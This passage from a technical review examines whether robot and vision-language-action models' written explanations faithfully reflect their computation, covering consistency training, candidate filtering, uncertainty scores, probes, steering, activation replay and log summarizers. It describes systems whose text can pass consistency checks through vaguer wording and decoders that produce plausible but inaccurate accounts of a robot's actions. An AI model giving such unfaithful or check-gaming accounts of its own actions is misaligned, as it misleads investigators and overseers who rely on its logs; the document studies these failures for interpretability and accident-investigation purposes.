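Foutter and colleagues report that Pinocchio improved faithfulness by 4% and 18% over two baselines. These figures are percentage-point differences in consistency between Pinocchio's score of 61.4 and the baselines' scores. On about 15,000 held-out American scenes, the gains were 2.4 and 17.4 points. In Germany, the planner's path error was about 4% larger than that of the planner rewarded only for path accuracy.

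The planner in the second row of the table received no reward for the content of its text, yet the share of its outputs that passed every check rose by almost 16 points. A car that drives more sensibly will more often match a sensible text, even if the planner doesn't use the text, so a higher pass rate doesn't by itself show that the text guides the driving.

### Hazards added to the scene

A more demanding test changes the scene and checks whether the text and the path both change. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to edit hazards into 66 German scenes, including fires on the road, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists. Each hazard was meant to require a different path and a different explanation. In one scene with an added cyclist, the planner rewarded only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing.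 The planner trained with Pinocchio changed its explanation and braked.

Overall, the Pinocchio planner recognised the hazard in its text and responded accordingly in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The claim that it was 1.6 times as responsive comes from these figures. With 66 scenes, 7.6% is five and 4.6% is about three, so the difference is two scenes and could easily be chance.

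The separate scores for text and path are more informative. The Pinocchio planner's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%) and its text in 12 (18.2%). If the two were independent, both would have responded appropriately in about four scenes, and they did so in five. The sample is too small to rule out a real connection, but most of the appropriate paths came without text that accounted for them, even though the developers had trained this planner for consistency.

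Foutter and colleagues describe the results as a directional signal, not a measure of driving ability, because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images. They also tested only single planned paths, not what would happen as the car kept driving.

### What training against a critic improves

The planner could have raised its scores in at least three ways. Its path could have started to depend more on the text. The text could have become a better description of a path that the planner still computed from the images. Or the text could have become vaguer, since a statement like "conditions call for care" is hard to contradict. Only the first change would make the log better evidence of why the car acted as it did.

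The planner's largest advantage over the one rewarded for matching expert reasoning was on the two checks that involve the path, so training changed more than the wording. But a check that the text and the path agree doesn't show which one changed to fit the other. Foutter and colleagues' main comparisons measure consistency, not how far the path shifts when someone edits the text. Running that edit test on the planner before and after this training would show much more directly which one changed.

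Another problem is that Gemini both produced the labels that Pinocchio learned from and graded the planner that Pinocchio had trained. Any mistake that Gemini makes regularly could be rewarded in training and graded well in the test. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that errors in Gemini's labels pass into the reward. They also suggest that the planner did worse on the first two pairs than the one rewarded for matching expert reasoning because Pinocchio was weak on those pairs. Grading by people who had no part in producing the labels would be a fairer test.

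Training a robot to pass a check can also make the check less useful to an investigator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of logs pass when the text controls the robot's path and 40% pass when it doesn't. A pass then doubles the odds that the text controls the path. If training raises the 40% to 80%, more logs would pass, but a pass would no longer be evidence either way.

### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

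Another way to make movements match the text is to filter them while the robot runs. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SEAL. The researchers trained a robot network to write its full plan, what it has done so far, and what it needs to do next. On familiar tasks, one version's plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the plan might be to pick up a can of soup, but the robot would grasp the cream cheese.

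SEAL leaves the network unchanged and works in three steps:

- The network generates ten candidate movement sequences for the current step of its plan.
- A simulator predicts how each would turn out.
- GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, compares the predicted final image with the plan and answers whether the plan has been fulfilled.

To save time, the robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

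Wu and colleagues ran 50 trials of each task in simulation. SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks, where they reported an 8% benefit from checking the movements. When they reworded the instructions or described the objects differently, success stayed above 91%. Success fell to 45% when they changed the background and camera position, still over 17% better than the next-best method. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, SEAL beat earlier methods by up to 15%, and generating ten candidates instead of one improved success by about the same amount.

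These results are a good reason to use SEAL when a simulator is available. In the experiments, the predictions came from copies of the same simulator in which the robot was acting, so they were much better than predictions for a physical robot are likely to be. GPT-4o can also misjudge partly hidden objects or fine contact between the gripper and an object. And if none of the ten candidates would carry out the plan, SEAL cannot select a good one.

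Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the outcome matches the plan, which is a different property from faithfulness to the computation. A match after selection tells us little about how the network produced the movement. Imagine a network that ignores its own text and reaches for the soup or the cream cheese with equal probability. The chance that at least one of ten candidates reaches for the soup is

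1 − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

so the robot would almost always have a movement that fits the plan "pick up the soup". Its log would show the plan followed by the right movement nearly every time, although the plan had no influence on any of the candidates.

The text affects which candidate the robot carries out because GPT-4o reads it. If an engineer changed the plan to "pick up the cream cheese", this robot would probably do so. An edit test on the whole system would therefore show that the robot's action depends on the text, while the same test on the network alone would show no dependence.

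A SEAL log would be far more useful if it kept the rejected candidates. If the first candidate passed the check against the plan, the check changed nothing. If six failed before one passed, the check explains why the robot didn't carry out those six. An engineer could test whether the network itself uses its text by having it generate many candidates under two different plans and counting how many fit each plan before any selection.

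### Comparing several descriptions of one object

To check a perception entry against the scene, someone has to know what was there. When a robot works alone for hours, nobody does, but the robot usually sees each object more than once and can compare its own descriptions of it.

Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, do this for DAAAM, a system that builds a map of a robot's surroundings and attaches a description to each object. A vision-language model writes the descriptions from camera images. If DAAAM picks a distant or partly blocked view, it stores a confident description that may be wrong, without marking it as doubtful. The extended system, UQ-DAAAM, adds a score for how doubtful each description is.

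It starts by choosing three good views of an object and having the model describe each one separately. A second network turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The system scales every vector to length 1 and then lengthens it by a factor

γ = exp(α(1 − p))

where p is the average probability that the model gave to the words it wrote and α is a constant that sets how strongly hesitation counts. The less sure the model was of its wording, the longer the vector. If Z is the table whose columns are these vectors, the uncertainty score is

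u = log det(ZᵀZ + λI)

The λ term is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant measures the squared volume that the vectors span, so descriptions whose vectors point in different directions score high.

For two descriptions with γ = 1, ignoring λ, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is their similarity. "A red bicycle" and "a bicycle, red" might have a similarity of 0.95, giving a determinant of about 0.10 and a score of −2.3. "A red bicycle" and "a metal railing" might have a similarity of 0.5, giving a determinant of 0.75 and a score of −0.3. If hesitant wording raised both values of γ to 1.2, each score would rise by about 0.7.

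The system treats an object as uncertain if its score is above a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set to flag the top 20% of objects in a separate calibration set. It then describes up to two more views of each uncertain object, and a language model merges all the descriptions. The model gives priority to the later views when descriptions conflict. If only the first three descriptions disagree, it keeps the alternatives, as in "white or gray". A reader can tell from that entry that the robot's evidence was mixed, which a single colour would have hidden.

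In seven recordings from a robot on a university campus, the system described 18,298 objects and took extra views of 34.6% of them. With two extra views allowed, uncertainty fell below the threshold for 92.3% of the uncertain objects, compared with 34.2% when the system spent the same number of extra descriptions on objects with poor views and 5.6% when it spent them on objects chosen at random.

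That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the other two strategies used many of their extra descriptions on objects that were not uncertain, and an object's score can't change without a new description. The formula also makes scores fall easily. Zhang and colleagues prove that a new description lowers the score whenever its overlap with the earlier ones exceeds γ² + λ − 1. For a confidently worded description, γ is close to 1 and λ is negligible, so almost any overlap is enough.

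Question answering is better evidence because it compares the robot's memory with known answers. Accuracy rose from 0.711 with plain DAAAM to 0.761, compared with 0.716 for extra views chosen at random and 0.738 for extra views of poorly seen objects. The average error in locating objects fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, but for the longest recordings it grew from 53.5 to 58.9 metres. The score is therefore moderately helpful for finding entries worth checking.

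A low score means only that the descriptions agree. If a glass door reflects a person in all three views, the model may mistake the reflection for a person each time, which would produce a low score. A fourth description that correctly identified the reflection would probably overlap less with the others than another mistaken one would, so it would lower the score less and might even raise it. An engineer can use a high score as a reason to distrust an entry but shouldn't treat a low one as confirmation. The score also doesn't indicate whether the planner used the entry.

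### Removing the cause of an accident

A log can correctly describe a real object even though the robot would have acted the same way without that object. The removal test described earlier checks for this by erasing the object. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) also erased something irrelevant, which such a test needs for comparison.

Oh and Lee trained five vision-language models on dashcam videos to describe a scene and then decide whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Some versions also learned to write a "what if" question and answer before deciding, such as what would have happened if a pedestrian had obeyed the signal. Oh and Lee took frames from just before a collision and hid either the object that caused it, an unrelated object or a random patch of background. They counted how often hiding each one changed the decision.

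People who did the same task changed their decisions mostly when the cause was missing. For the models, it made almost no difference whether the missing object was the cause. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on "what if" text changed its decision in 52.4% of cases without the cause, 54.6% without an unrelated object and 51.9% without a patch of background. Across all 16 versions, the rates for causal and unrelated objects differed by less than 7 percentage points, and the rate was sometimes higher for unrelated objects.

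The "what if" text did change the models' decisions in general. On videos without an accident, the same Qwen model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the version trained without such text. In a consistency check, a car that brakes this often will frequently appear to be acting on text that mentions a hazard, even if it would have braked anyway.

Oh and Lee conclude that the models' decisions aren't based on the causes of the accidents. The masking result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they don't report how often a model changes its decision when it sees the same unaltered video twice. This could happen often. In a separate test on videos where stopping was correct, the Qwen model chose to stop in 45.7% of single answers, but at least one of 16 answers was right for 97.1% of the videos. If the masking test also sampled answers at random,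 much of the roughly 50% could be chance, and a real but modest response to the cause would be hard to detect.

An investigator who uses this test on a crash should therefore also replay the unaltered recording many times, as in the corridor example. If the decision changes far more often when the pedestrian is erased than when a parked van is erased or the recording is left unaltered, she has good evidence that the pedestrian affected the decision. She would still need an edit test to find out whether the log's sentence about the pedestrian affected it too.

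## Comparing the log with the network's internal activity

An edit test can show that a robot's movement depends on the text in its log, but not whether the text describes what the network computed. An engineer with access to the network can look for evidence of that in its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between its inputs and its output.

### Training a probe

A VLA processes its inputs in a series of layers, and each layer produces long vectors. No single number was designed to mean "object grasped", but some weighted combination may still track whether the gripper is holding something. A probe is a small classifier that looks for such a combination. The engineer records the network's activity over many runs, labels each moment by whether the object was held, and fits the weights. For a vector h, a linear probe computes

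ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

where w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The network itself stays unchanged.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenVLA in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. They ran it on ten simulated tasks, all of which involved putting a black bowl on a plate, and collected five successful runs of each. At every time step they saved a vector of 4,096 numbers from each of 33 layers. The simulator tracks every object, so a program could label facts such as "bowl on plate" and "bowl grasped". They tested the probes on whole runs kept out of training, because neighbouring moments in one run are nearly identical.

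The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers. Lu and colleagues then built a live display that shows the predicted facts beside the camera picture, with a slider for going back through a finished run.

An engineer could add the robot's log to such a display and compare the two line by line. Suppose the log has "object grasped" at 6.2 seconds, but the probe's output for that moment is 0.08. She would check the gripper's sensors. If the gripper was empty, the log entry was wrong and the network's activity probably reflected the true state. If the gripper was holding the object, either the network had failed to register the grasp or the probe was wrong. To tell which, she would need to know how often the probe is wrong at similar moments.

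### When 90% accuracy means little

In an invented test set of 1,000 moments, the robot was holding the object in 850. A program that always outputs "held", without using any data from the network, is right 85% of the time. The table compares this program with two probes that are each 90% accurate.

| | Always "held" | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the object was held | 850 of 850 | 840 of 850 | 765 of 850 |
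| Correct when the gripper was empty | 0 of 150 | 60 of 150 | 135 of 150 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 69% | 90% |
| Share of "held" outputs that are correct | 85% | 90% | 98% |

The engineer mainly wants to catch log entries that report a grasp when the gripper was empty. Probe A misses 90 of the 150 empty moments, so when it agrees with the log, her confidence in the entry should rise only from 85% to 90%. Its disagreement is more informative, because when it outputs "not held", it is right 60 times out of 70, compared with 135 out of 220 for probe B.

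Lu and colleagues' 90% is hard to interpret for the same reason. They dropped any fact that was true in under 1% or over 99% of the training moments, but a probe could still score 98% on a fact that was true 2% of the time by always answering "no". They don't report how well a constant answer would have done. They do acknowledge that probing was easy because the objects and goals varied so little between tasks.

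### What a control task adds

A probe could still achieve high balanced accuracy through memorisation. In a successful run, the robot reaches for the bowl, holds it for a while and lets go, so the stage of the task nearly determines whether the bowl is held. A probe with 4,096 weights might detect the middle of a particular task and output "held", even if the activity contained no information about the grip.

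A control task measures how accurate a probe can be through memorisation alone. The engineer divides each of the ten tasks into ten stages by elapsed time, tosses a coin once for each of the 100 combinations of task and stage, and labels every moment in that combination "heads" or "tails" to match. The labels are unrelated to the robot's grip, but they are the same in the training and test runs, so a probe can learn them by recognising each combination and memorising its label.

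Suppose the probe's balanced accuracy is 90% for grasping. If the same kind of probe reaches 85% on the coin labels, memorisation could explain nearly all of the grasping result. If it reaches only 55%, the 90% is much better evidence that the activity contains information about grasping. Lu and colleagues report no control task.

Even a probe that does far better on the real labels may be detecting something that merely accompanies a grasp, such as closed gripper fingers in the camera image. Testing it on runs in which the gripper closes on empty air would show whether it detects the grasp itself. Lu and colleagues kept only successful runs, which probably contain few such moments.

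### Information that doesn't control the movement

Finding a fact in a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it. A camera image of a corridor contains the colour of the walls, and much of that information may persist through many layers. A probe could then read the colour perfectly, even if the robot would move the same way whatever the colour.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that a VLA can encode what kind of instruction it received and still not follow it. A linear probe on the late layers of each of the five VLAs they studied identified the category of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they instructed π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

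The paper overstates its results when it describes the robots' behavior as largely unaffected by the instruction. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the scene doesn't reveal the goal, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on a group of tasks where the scene reveals more about it. π0.5 seems to need the instruction to select a task, but to ignore the word "not".

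Information can also influence the movement but be too weak to decide it. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied world action models, which predict upcoming video as well as movements. Some of these models kept reaching for the object they had learned to favour, whatever the instruction. A probe could still find some information about the instructed object, though much less than in models trained to follow instructions. For one model, the probe's balanced accuracy, averaged over layers, rose from 51.5%, close to guessing, to 77.5% after that training.

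Ji and colleagues proposed that two signals compete in the parts of the activity that correspond to the objects in the image. Suppose the model favours object B. Let v_A and v_B be the activity due to each object's appearance, P the learned preference and I the effect of the instruction:

| Instruction | Activity at A | Activity at B |
|---|---|---|
| pick up A | v_A + I | v_B + P |
| pick up B | v_A | v_B + P + I |

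Subtracting B's activity from A's gives v_A − v_B − P + I under the first instruction and v_A − v_B − P − I under the second. Half the difference between these two results is the instruction signal, I, so the researchers could calculate it and strengthen it at the object the instruction named.

On a set of picking tasks, this raised the success rate from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining. An alternative change, shifting the preference signal to the instructed object, gave 50.8%. Before either change, a log entry naming the instructed object could have matched information in the model's internal activity while the arm reached for something else.

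### Changing the activity

Ji and colleagues' experiment is an edit test on the network's activity instead of its text. Researchers often call such a change steering.

An early example with VLAs is Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. In each layer they studied, the output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an amount that depends on the input:

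output = f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + …

They worked out which words each fixed vector would make the network more likely to produce. If a vector's top words were about slowness, they put the vector in a "slow" group. Then, while the robot ran, they replaced the amount f for every vector in the group with the same constant.

In simulation, activating "fast" groups in OpenVLA produced movements about 28% larger on average than activating "slow" groups. Häon and colleagues also tested a version of π0 on a real arm, with ten runs per condition. The "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements, while randomly chosen vectors had little effect. But the "high" and "fast" groups produced about the same movements as no intervention. The researchers suggest that the network may already have represented its normal movements as high and fast.

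In the speed test, the network computed a movement under every condition from the same camera images, but the arm carried out only the movement from the unaltered network. This compares single decisions fairly, but it doesn't show that a steered robot would have finished the task more slowly. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out the general difficulty that a robot's internal activity changes its movement, which changes what the robot senses next and so its later activity.

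Steering shows that some internal activity can change a movement, but an investigator needs to know whether it did so in a particular case. Suppose a robot's log contains the entry "moving slowly, mug is full". Even if raising the activity of the "slow" group slows the robot, the group may not have slowed it on this occasion. To test this, the engineer should check whether the group was unusually active at the time, lower its activity to the usual level, and see whether the planned movement speeds up. She would also have to show that the full mug raised the activity, for instance by editing the image so that the mug looks empty and checking whether the activity falls.

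If lowering the group makes no difference, the robot may still have relied on the same information elsewhere in the network. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, each number in a layer mixes parts of many quantities, and each quantity is spread over several numbers. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested. Other features probably carried the same information, much as either the person or the timeout could have made the corridor robot stop.

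Rewriting the activity as features can also lose information needed for the movement. In one test, Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activity over the 50 parts of the upcoming action before rebuilding it from features. The reconstruction was over 95% accurate by the usual numerical measure, but when it replaced the original activity, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

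### Replaying one task's activity in another scene

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced far more of the activity. They recorded a VLA doing one task, then overwrote its activity with the recording at every step while it was supposed to do a different task in a different scene. They compared the resulting movements with those of both tasks. With near-ties left out, π0.5's movements were closer to those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time over 1,968 pairs of runs. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

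A repeat of the experiment used a physical arm running π0.5 and two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When the network's internal activity was replaced with activity from the block-stacking task, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 runs, even though the instruction was about the toy. With the reverse replacement, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs. Without any replacement, it never did the wrong task.

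The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, even when nothing was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed positions rather than to objects. If so, "reaching for the place where the block usually is" would describe the computation more accurately than the log entry "reaching for block".

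That conclusion seems too strong to us. The part of π0.5 that generates movements has 18 layers, and the researchers overwrote the last two. By then the network has presumably almost finished computing the movement, so overwriting those layers is close to replaying the recorded movement. Without the overwriting, the same arm went to the object's new position, which suggests that the network normally uses the object's position.

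An engineer can learn more about a robot's reasons by changing activity earlier in the computation. Grant and colleagues also ran VLAs without an instruction and edited the activity where the instruction would have been, in the part of the network that processes images and language. In four of five designs this restored the choice of goal, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not. An engineer who wants to test the entry "goal: stack blocks" would therefore do better to edit activity in that part than in the last layers before the motors.

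### Reasoning in vectors

Because text is slow to generate, some newer VLAs reason in vectors instead of words. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026), for example, describes a network that learns from written reasoning during training but generates none when the robot runs. As with ERVLA, the log has no reasoning text to check, though it could store the vectors.

In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) give another reason for avoiding text: one written step usually covers many separate movements, so it gives little information about the next one. Their network produces up to two "thoughts", encodes each as 128 numbers, and uses them to plan the next 16 steps of movement without ever turning them into text. During training, a second copy of the network must also predict the correct movements from the same codes. The second copy's weights are a running average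 of the first's, so the two are very similar, and codes that work for both could still mean nothing to a person.

When Wu, Matsushima and Ota moved objects in a simulated benchmark, their method had an average success rate of 39.3%, compared with 26.8% for π0.5. But they write that better action prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning is good.

Researchers inspected the robot's thoughts, which are vectors, by reducing them to points on a plot and following how the points moved during a run. In one test, a robot was picking up green socks when someone threw the socks from its left to its right. The points first followed the pattern of runs with the socks on the left, then ended near the pattern of runs with the socks on the right. The vectors may therefore contain the socks' position, or they may just reflect the changed camera view or the arm's new pose. An engineer could train a probe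 on the vectors to predict which side the socks are on. To test whether the network uses that information, she could take the vectors from a run with the socks on the right, insert them while the socks are on the left, and see which way the arm moves.

### Turning the vectors into text

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) trains a student network to replace a teacher network's written reasoning with six vectors. This makes the student about seven times faster than an earlier network of the same size that writes its reasoning as text. An added decoder can turn the vectors into sentences.

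The decoder is a small language model that takes the six vectors as an additional input. Training it has two stages:

- For 3,000 rounds, the decoder learns to reproduce the teacher's best reasoning text from the student's vectors, while the student learns too.
- For another 1,500 rounds, the decoder stays fixed and the student adjusts its vectors so that they favour the teacher's best text over its worst.

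The second stage minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(g | z) / p₀(g) ) − log( p(b | z) / p₀(b) ) ] )

Here z is the set of vectors, g and b are the teacher's good and bad texts, p is the probability the decoder assigns to a text when given the vectors, p₀ is the probability it assigns without them, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the vectors raise the probability of the good text more than that of the bad one. Rewards for correct answers and good paths determine the ranking of the teacher's texts.

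This training connects the vectors to the text to some extent, since the decoder has to get from them whatever distinguishes good reasoning from bad. But the teacher always writes the target text, and nothing in the loss compares the decoder's text with how the student chose its movement. The decoder is also a language model that has learned what robot plans usually look like, so it can write a sensible plan even if the vectors are unclear.

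The robot doesn't need the text to move. A separate network generates its movements from activity that the student computes after the six vectors, so the decoder can stay switched off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder sometimes produces "plausible but inaccurate descriptions", and note that this doesn't affect the robot's actions. This is a problem for anyone reading the log, because the robot can perform well while its text is wrong. Huang and colleagues give examples of decoded text that is shorter and clearer than the teacher's, but they don't measure whether the decoded text is faithful.

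One way to measure how much the decoder's text depends on the vectors is to give it vectors from a different scene. If the six vectors come from a run in which the robot reached for a red cup, the text should describe reaching for a red cup even when the current task is to fetch a blue one. If the text barely changes, the decoder is mostly writing a likely plan.

Failed runs would be especially useful for this test, because on successful runs a decoder that describes the vectors would usually produce the same text as one that writes likely plans. When the robot is about to take the wrong cup, the decoder that writes likely plans will name the right cup, while the one that describes the vectors should name the wrong cup if the mistake is already present in the vectors.

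These tests would show that the text describes the vectors, but not that the vectors control the movement. To test that, the engineer would replace the six vectors, rerun the student from that point, and check both the text and the arm's movement. If both switch from the blue cup to the red one, the text is good evidence of the plan behind the movement. If only the text switches, the decoder may be describing the vectors correctly, but the robot isn't using them to choose the cup.

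### Access, cost and new surroundings

All these methods require the network's weights, or a developer willing to run the tests. An outside investigator usually has neither for a commercial robot, so she depends on the company whose product she is investigating.

Storing the activity is possible but takes a lot of space. One vector from each of OpenVLA's 33 layers comes to 135,168 numbers per time step. At two bytes per number and five steps a second, that is almost 5 gigabytes an hour. Keeping only two layers, as Lu and colleagues' display does, would reduce it to about 0.3 gigabytes an hour. A developer could also save the inputs and the exact version of the network and recompute the activity later.

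A linear probe needs very little computation, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses one to monitor π0.5 while it runs. Getting labels is often harder, because outside a simulator someone has to establish whether the object was in the gripper. Interventions take much more computation. Grant and colleagues ran over 420,000 simulated episodes and trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, although testing one log entry from one incident would take far fewer runs.

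Probes may also fail in new surroundings. Lu and colleagues used the same objects in nearly the same places throughout, so their results are little evidence of how well the probes would work in a different kitchen. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of an internal vector can change between models, tasks and times, so one associated with "up" in one setting may do something else in another. An engineer should test a probe on scenes and failed runs that were not in its training data before trusting its output for a crash somewhere new. She should also test it again whenever the developer updates the network.

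## Summaries written afterwards and how people read them

A supervisor or customer who wants to know why a robot stopped will probably read a short summary that another program wrote from the robot's log. They will rarely read the log itself line by line, let alone measure activity inside the robot's network. The summarizing program can't recover information missing from the log, and it can add mistakes.

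### Answers computed from the log

An early program of this kind let people question the CoBots, service robots developed at Carnegie Mellon University, about their past tasks. As Perera and Veloso (2018) explain in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, the robots already recorded every message between their modules, on more than 50 channels, for debugging. The program took the robot's position and current task from two of those channels and built an index that listed each task's type, duration and distance.

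It then turns a user's question into an operation and a set of filters. "What was the farthest you had to travel while delivering a book?" becomes

MAX(quantity = distance, task = delivery, object = book)

The program selects the book deliveries and returns the largest distance. Other operations find the smallest value, an average or a total, or count the matching tasks.

Because the answers come from fixed templates, the program can't make up an event, but it can misinterpret the question. It labels the role of each word, looks up what the phrase means in a store of earlier phrases, and asks the user if it finds nothing. Perera and Veloso tested this on 133 questions, starting with an empty store. By the end, the program made fewer than two errors in seven questions, counting each request to the user as an error. A misinterpreted question can produce a correct answer to something the user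 didn't ask. In one of their examples, the "fastest" task is the one that took the least time, so a slow trip of two metres could count as the fastest.

To help users catch mistakes, the program gives what Perera and Veloso call checkable answers. When asked for its shortest task, the robot replies that it took 42 seconds, and that it left office O713 at 1:41:01 pm, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43. The user can subtract the times to check the total. Another printed answer gives 14 escort tasks, a total of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.50 seconds, but 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5. Someone may have swapped two digits, but a reader can find the error without seeing the log.

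The check covers only the arithmetic, so it would not catch the program taking "delivering" to mean "escorting". The answers are also only about time and distance, so a user could learn how long the robot stood in a corridor but not why.

### Narrating what the sensors recorded

Later programs used language models to write freely. Love and colleagues describe one from 2023, REFLECT, which builds an event summary from the robot's plan, sound recordings, and a list of the objects in view and how they are arranged. REFLECT uses the summary to check whether each step of the plan succeeded. If a step failed, a language model looks for a fault in how the robot carried it out; otherwise, the model looks for a fault in the plan. A mistake in the check could therefore lead the model to report a fault that doesn't exist. For example, if the object list puts a cup in the sink when it is beside the sink,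 REFLECT marks the step as successful and the model looks for an error in a correct plan.

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, a system that narrates a robot's activity as it happens or afterwards. The table lists RONAR's steps and the errors each could introduce. These errors are inferred from the system's design; Wang and colleagues did not count them.

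| Step | What RONAR does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Align | Takes a frame every 0.2 seconds, with the nearest reading from each sensor | Loses the order of events that fall in the same frame |
| Select | Keeps a frame after enough movement, or when the planner changes state | Omits events with little movement |
| Pick an image | Uses the clearest image within a second of the selected frame | Shows the scene before or after the event |
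| Describe | Lists nearby objects and turns joint readings and the plan into text | Omits distant objects or mislabels near ones |
| Narrate | Gives a language model the new description and all earlier narration | Carries an earlier mistake forward or invents a connection |

In the corridor log, the detection at 12.0 seconds and the hold at 12.1 could fall in the same frame. The accompanying image could come from 11 seconds, before anyone had appeared.

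Wang and colleagues tested RONAR's frame selection by recording a home robot doing four chores, such as putting a cup in a sink, and having experts mark when it failed. A run had about 1,018 frames on average, and RONAR kept about 30 of them at the setting they used. One of the kept frames was within 1.5 seconds of the failure in only 62% of failures. The narration may still mention some of the other failures, because a later frame can show the consequences, but the language model receives no data from the moment of failure.

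Keeping only the frames in which the planner changed state gave about 12 frames and caught 57% of the failures. RONAR added 18 more frames by tracking movement, but this raised the share only to 62%. One reason may be that RONAR counts only above-average movement, so a robot that unexpectedly stands still adds nothing towards triggering the next frame.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave RONAR's narrations an average overall score of 4.50, compared with 4.13 for a language model that worked from the raw data and 2.81 for REFLECT. They rated how natural, informative and coherent the text was, but not whether it was true, so these scores mostly measure how plausible the narrations were.

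A second test is better evidence that the narrations are useful. Twenty-four people tried to work out when and why the robot failed in four recorded runs, using a different display for each run. They did best with RONAR's selected frames and narration, according to Wang and colleagues. Adding plots of all the sensor readings to the video did not make people more accurate. All four failures came from the cup-and-sink task, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

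### How often explanations contain false statements

A simpler approach, from 2024, gives a language model the robot's ROS 2 logs and lets users ask it questions. These models struggle with long logs, so some programs first retrieve only the lines that seem relevant to the question. This filtering can favour the explanation the user already has in mind. If a user asks "why did you stop for the person?", a search may return "person 0.62" and miss "timeout", which shares no words with the question.

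Love and colleagues measured how often explanations from logs are wrong. They put their TIAGo home robot through 20 situations with known causes, such as an obstacle in its way or a person who refused to help, and recorded three versions of each. They asked three questions about each recording, so each method had to produce 180 explanations. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one.

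The first method in the table gives all the logs to one language model. The others use five small explanation programs, one for each part of the robot's software. One of these methods merges the output of all five programs, and the last, HEXAR, picks the program that best fits the question.

| Method | Named the true cause | Contained a false statement | Named the cause with nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|
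| One language model reads everything | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| Five explanations merged | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| One explanation selected (HEXAR) | 97% | 7% | 93% |

The merged explanations usually named the true cause, but almost a third also contained something false. In one case the robot hadn't moved because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. The merged explanation correctly gave this cause but added that the robot's plan was also wrong because it had skipped the kitchen, where the coffee was. The plan had no fault, but the program that explains plans had been asked about a failure unrelated to planning and reported one anyway. A reader who confirmed that the robot was charging would have little reason to doubt the rest.

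HEXAR avoids most of this by first looking for a module that reported a failure, then running only the program that explains that module. It chose the right program 179 times out of 180, partly because each test situation had one main cause in one module. If a person in the corridor slowed the route search until it timed out, an explanation from the planner alone could easily leave out the person. All the methods used phi4, a language model small enough for a consumer graphics card, so a larger or newer model might make fewer false statements.

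### Starting from an explicit model of what the robot knows

Another way to limit what a language model invents is to have ordinary software work out the facts and use the model only for the wording. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*. In 18 recorded runs, their robot arm and a person together inspected trays of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. An ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things the robot can represent and the relations between them, stores each run's duration, number of tasks and cost.

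The software then compares the runs using fixed rules. It records which of two runs had the lower cost, and it labels a run "typical" if all three of its values fall within the narrowest ranges that cover at least 68% of the runs. Another program writes these facts out in stiff sentences, and a language model shortens them.

At the most detailed setting, the shortening cut the average text from 1,789 words to 132. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues report that the meaning survived, based on similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they calculated these scores by counting the words the two texts share, ignoring very common ones. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so they would score 1 despite having opposite meanings. The researchers read the explanations to look for unexpected content but give no count of false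 statements.

One example shows how a summary can lose a fact. The first summary describes Plan X as typical and Plan Y as atypical. When a user asks for a shorter one, the new summary still calls Plan X typical but drops the label for Plan Y. The word "cheaper" can also mislead readers into thinking of money. Cost here is the number of times the robot was unsure about a case and left it for the person to check.

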